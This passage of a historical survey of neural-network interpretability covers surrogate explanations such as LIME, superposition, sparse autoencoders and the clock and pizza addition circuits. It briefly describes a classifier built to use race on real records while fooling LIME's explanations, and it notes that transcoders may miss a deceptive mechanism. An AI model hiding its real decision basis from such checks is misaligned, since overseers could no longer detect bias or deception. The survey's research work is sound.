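Nobody took these steps partly because there were few deep networks to try them on. In a magazine article, Hinton described networks with a single hidden layer between input and output as the most common type. Researchers also had many other questions. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote in *Perspectives in Memory Research* that most work was exploratory, because even the simplest networks behave in ways "not easy to describe analytically". By the time deep networks became practical, research on rule extraction had also declined, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues tentatively attribute to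 reduced interest in neural networks.

Computing power limited larger experiments. Testing every pair of hidden units in the 2006 digit network for redundancy would have taken 4,498,500 runs through the test images, and training the network once had taken about a week.

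## How later research responded: imitate the network, replace the unit, or return to small networks

By the mid-2010s deep networks were in wide use, and far more people wanted explanations of them. Some researchers fitted a readable model to a network's outputs, as Craven and Shavlik had done with TREPAN. Others continued to look inside the network but stopped assuming that single units were the right things to label. Still others went back to networks small enough to explain completely. Only some of this research cites the earlier work it resembles.

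### LIME: a simple model around one input

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. A TREPAN tree has to match the network on all inputs, whereas LIME explains one decision at a time, with a simple model that only has to match the network on similar inputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and collects the network's output for each copy. It then chooses

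the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the original. Ω(g) penalises the complexity of g, such as the number of words it uses. The simple model g is usually a weighted sum, and its weights serve as the explanation.

Exclusive-or shows how much depends on these similarity weights. Take the input (1, 0), for which the answer is 1. Give a weight of 1 to this input, ½ to the two inputs that differ from it in one place, and ¼ to the one that differs in both. The best weighted sum is

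g = 0.44 + 0.33x₁ − 0.33x₂

According to this explanation, the first input supports the answer and the second opposes it. That is right for small changes, since turning the first input off or the second one on changes the answer. Around (0, 1) the signs reverse. If all four input combinations count equally, both weights are 0 and neither input seems to matter.

In a companion paper of the same year, Ribeiro and his colleagues acknowledged earlier surrogate methods, including Craven and Shavlik's, which learn a readable model from the predictions of a black box.

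They also tested whether the explanations helped people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. At first, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

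Like TREPAN, LIME learns from made-up inputs, which can mislead it. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Singh and colleagues built a classifier that used race to judge real records but switched to a harmless variable when a record looked artificially altered. LIME's explanations mostly pointed to the harmless variable.

### Rudin's objection

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. A surrogate that always gave the same answer as the network could replace it. But when a surrogate's answer differs from the network's, as the TREPAN tree's sometimes did for promoters, its explanation is wrong, and users may not know when this happens.

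Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities. One of her examples was predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences.

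Rudin's case is harder to make for photographs, where a single pixel means little. She and her colleagues proposed networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues replied in 2021 that these networks compare hidden activations, and that two parts with similar activations may not look similar to a person. They could change the matches by altering a picture in ways people hardly notice.

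A readable model does not always help its users. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with a simple formula's help. People who could see the formula were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more information to take in. Rudin's advice also does not help anyone who has to examine a network already in use.

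### Superposition: more features than units

A surrogate does not explain the hidden units or why so many of them have several roles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a layer represents more features than it has units. They use "feature" to mean, roughly, a property of the input that a large enough network would give its own unit. Most features are rare. For example, few passages of text mention any particular person. Two rare features seldom occur together, so they can share space in the layer.

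They demonstrated this with a small autoencoder:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features and h is the shorter hidden layer. ReLU, the function that rectified units apply, turns negative numbers into 0. The network uses the same weights W in both directions.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden value. With weights of 1 and −1, and b = 0, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is present, with a strength of 0.6, then h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Both results are correct. The network fails only when both features are present. With the same strengths, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

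Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, and that its strength is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average squared errors are

both features share the hidden value: p²/3

one feature is kept, and the output for the other is always its average: p/3 − p²/4

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing lowers the error from 0.031 to 0.003. If errors on the second feature matter only a tenth as much, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues found, by calculation and by training many such networks, that the best solution changes abruptly at boundaries like these.

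Sharing is worthwhile only with the ReLU. Without it, a first feature of 0.8 would also produce an output of −0.8 for the second. The explanation of the linear case builds on the analysis of linear networks by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, so the theory of shallow networks contributed directly to this work.

With three features and two hidden values, each feature is a direction in a plane. The network can ignore one feature, point two of them in opposite directions, or spread all three 120 degrees apart. The table shows the result in each case when every present feature has strength 1 and the biases are 0.

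| Features present | Feature 3 ignored | 2 and 3 opposite | All three at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | correct | correct | correct |
| 3 only | 3 lost | correct | correct |
| 1 and 2 | correct | correct | both at half strength |
| 2 and 3 | 3 lost | both lost | both at half strength |
| all three | 3 lost | 2 and 3 lost | all lost |

If features are rare, the rows with one feature matter most, and both forms of sharing get them right. When two features are present, which arrangement has less error depends on the features' strengths. Summed over the three possible pairs, the squared error is 1.5 for the 120-degree arrangement and 2 for the opposite one. If strengths instead vary evenly between 0 and 1, the opposite arrangement does better, with an average error of 0.333 compared with 0.375. Elhage and colleagues left the 120-degree arrangement out of their theoretical comparison for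 three features, but similar shapes appeared in training. With five features and two hidden values, the network kept only the two most important features when all were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon.

The 120-degree arrangement also shows why single units can be hard to name. Suppose the three directions are (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). The first hidden value then responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs, and the second responds to all three. So neither hidden value stands for a single feature, even though each feature has its own direction.

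These networks were trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. They also say that superposition is not a new idea, and connect it with distributed codes and with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than the list has entries.

### A sparse autoencoder on 512 units

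In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to find directions that might correspond to features in a small transformer language model. Transformers alternate attention layers, which carry information between positions in a text, with ordinary hidden layers. This model had one layer of each kind, with 512 units in the hidden layer. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

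They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of those 512 units:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of 512 activations, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights eᵢ and dᵢ and the biases to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The sparse autoencoder is itself a network with one hidden layer. The autoencoders of the 1980s had narrow hidden layers, but the main one in this study had 4,096 hidden units, eight times as many as its inputs.

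The penalty makes a useful answer possible. The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce the same activations as strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The strengths sum to 1 in the first description and 2.5 in the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active. No unit in the layer responded specifically to Arabic script, and the unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages. When Bricken's group performed the removal test by setting the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the feature at a high value, the model produced Arabic script.

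For a broader check, one member of the group rated 162 features and units without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units, where 0 meant he could not even guess what a unit represented. He judged examples from the whole range of activation because the strongest examples alone, like the inputs produced by activation maximisation, make many units with several roles look as if they had only one.

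Replacing the 512 activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of what the hidden layer contributes to the model's predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. The group warned against taking these percentages too literally, since each further gain may require many more features. Of the 4,096 features, they set aside 460 that were never or almost never active.

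Superposition is not the only reason a unit can have several roles. Bricken's group had first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which few units, or even only one, are active at once, but the units were still hard to name. They explained this with a single on-off unit and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the unit turns on only for A, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the unit with two roles, even without superposition.

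### Whether the features return

A feature that depends on random starting weights is weak evidence about the network. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different starting weights, then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on it. They looked for counterparts to four of the original features, which responded to Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as text. The counterparts' activations correlated with those of the originals at 0.85 to 0.92. But the researchers had chosen these four features because they were easy to check.

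Later studies kept the network fixed and retrained only the sparse autoencoder. Early results were favourable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two random seeds, which determine the starting weights, and reported that training was robust to the choice of seed.

The results in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) are less reassuring. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46 degrees) and the weights that detect them did too. Only 42% of about 33,000 features were shared for a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared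 in none of the others.

The design of the autoencoder explains part of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older design, which penalises the sum of the feature strengths, than with a newer one that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Larger dictionaries lowered the overlap and longer training raised it. The earlier studies had used smaller dictionaries and the older design.

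Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures of overlap, from the average similarity of the best matches to a strict count like Paulo and Belrose's.

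The features that rarely returned had little effect on the model. Gerasimov's group removed them from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next word. The group removed four of them for every stable feature because they were active less often, but removing the stable ones still worsened predictions much more. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

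The unstable features differed from run to run but spanned largely the same subspace, so the runs apparently produced different sets of directions within it. Similarly, NETtalk's three networks shared a cluster tree but had no matching units, and training a linear autoencoder determines the subspace its hidden units span but not the individual units. In the recent experiments, though, the network stayed the same, so all the variation came from the tool used to interpret it.

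Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Gerasimov's results suggest that each missing feature usually matters little on its own. But Paulo and Belrose found well-explained features that appeared in only one run, so failing to find a feature with a single autoencoder doesn't show that the network lacks it.

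A clear description of a feature does not show that training produced it. Bricken's group shuffled the weights of their transformer, trained an autoencoder on the result, and could make little sense of the features it found, apart from those for single words or word fragments. But Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and others in which features from autoencoders trained on random transformers still received plausible automatic descriptions. Elman did not report a control with shuffled or random weights for his tree of words in 1990.

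### Adding numbers on a circle

In 2023, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues returned to a small network that people could explain almost completely. It was a transformer with one attention layer and 512 hidden units, and it had learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 30, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these training pairs, and it answered the other pairs correctly only after thousands more passes through the training data, a delay researchers call grokking.

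The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, and adds them by adding angles. It uses five circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn, so the number a has the angle A = 2πka/113 and b has the angle B = 2πkb/113. The network computes the position of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

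cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then compares this position with that of every possible answer c:

score of c = the sum over the five frequencies of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. In the main network the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140 degrees and 30 is at 258 degrees, so

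cos(A + B) = (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98) = 0.79

The second identity gives a sine of 0.62. These are the coordinates of the point at 38 degrees, where 17 lies on this circle.

| Possible answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

The table shows why one circle is not enough. On the circle with frequency 14, the numbers 17 and 25 are neighbours, and their scores are almost equal. They are further apart on some of the other circles, so their total scores are clearly different. These scores give every frequency the same weight, which the trained network does only approximately.

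Nanda's group found the circles by breaking the weights down into waves of different frequencies. They tested the explanation by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions worse, but removing any other frequency, or everything except the five, did no harm. They also used the explanation to follow training, and found that the circles were already forming while the network still failed on new pairs, so the sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual process.

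As with the symmetry network, the researchers learned the method by studying the network, and they could check it against every possible input. But they explained the network through frequencies shared by many units rather than a separate job for each of the 512. Other training runs produced networks that used different frequencies.

The algorithm can also vary. Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues examined similar transformers whose attention layer only added the representations of the two numbers. These networks found the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. In the example, the midpoint of 100 and 30 lies at 199 degrees. Doubling this gives 398 degrees, which is the same direction as 38. ReLU units can approximately double an angle u because they can compute |cos u| − |sin u|, which has the same sign as cos 2u.

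Zhong's group called this the pizza algorithm and the earlier one the clock. The two differ when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, so a pizza network gets only a weak signal from that circle, while a clock network doesn't have this problem. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn either algorithm, and some networks ran several in parallel.

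An explanation can therefore pass the naming, prediction and removal tests for one network and still be wrong about another that does the same task equally well. Both algorithms represent numbers on circles, but this more general description does not explain how the networks add.

### How far such explanations reach in large models

Researchers have explained the addition network more completely than any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems of its time. They have extracted features from much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to scale to frontier models. Methods that need little computing power give only a coarse picture, while finer ones, such as searching for circuits, can need more than is practical.

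A list of features also does not explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Cross-layer transcoders address this. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a hidden layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later hidden layers. Researchers can replace every hidden layer with its transcoder and trace how features influence one another.

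Barez and colleagues report that when all the hidden layers of an 18-layer transformer were replaced this way, the model's most likely next word matched the original's for only about half of the test texts. Researchers can make the match exact for a single text, but only by keeping the original model's attention patterns and adding a correction at every layer for whatever the features missed. An exact match therefore does not show that the features account for the whole computation.

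The cost rises steeply with depth. For L layers of width d, with e times as many features as units of width, the number of weights is

(ed²/2)(L² + 3L)

Going from 18 layers to 90 at the same width multiplies this number by 22. Training such a set for Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized model, took about 3,844 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Many current models also use only a few of many alternative hidden layers for each input. Changing an activation may alter which of these layers the model uses later, which makes the effect harder to trace.

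All these tools replace the network with a more readable model, so they have the same problem as other surrogates. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers search the transcoders for deception and find none, the original network may still have a deceptive mechanism that the transcoders did not capture. The survey recommends combining interpretability with other safety measures and notes that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

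### Whether today's researchers overlooked earlier work

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe a dispute that began when research called "mechanistic" moved from image networks to language models. Much of the early mechanistic work had appeared on blogs and forums. Language-processing researchers had already developed their own ways of looking inside language models, and the two groups knew little about each other. Many language researchers complained that the mechanistic researchers were "rediscovering" existing methods. The mechanistic researchers answered that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the argument eventually helped both sides, and point out that people now often count probing, an older method that trains a simple classifier on a layer's activations, as mechanistic.

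That complaint was mainly about methods of the 2010s. The evidence on the older networks is mixed. Barez and colleagues include Hinton's family tree network and the recurrent networks in the field's history. Bricken's group describes its decomposition as a standard one from dictionary learning, which grew out of vision research in the 1990s. Sparse autoencoders therefore have a documented origin in dictionary learning and only resemble the analysis of NETtalk.

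Hu and colleagues see a close parallel between research on image networks and earlier work in neuroscience. Neuroscientists first studied single cells that respond to faces, then patterns across many cells, and then asked which of those patterns the rest of the brain uses. Decades later, research on image networks moved from finding units that detect objects to testing whether the network uses those units.
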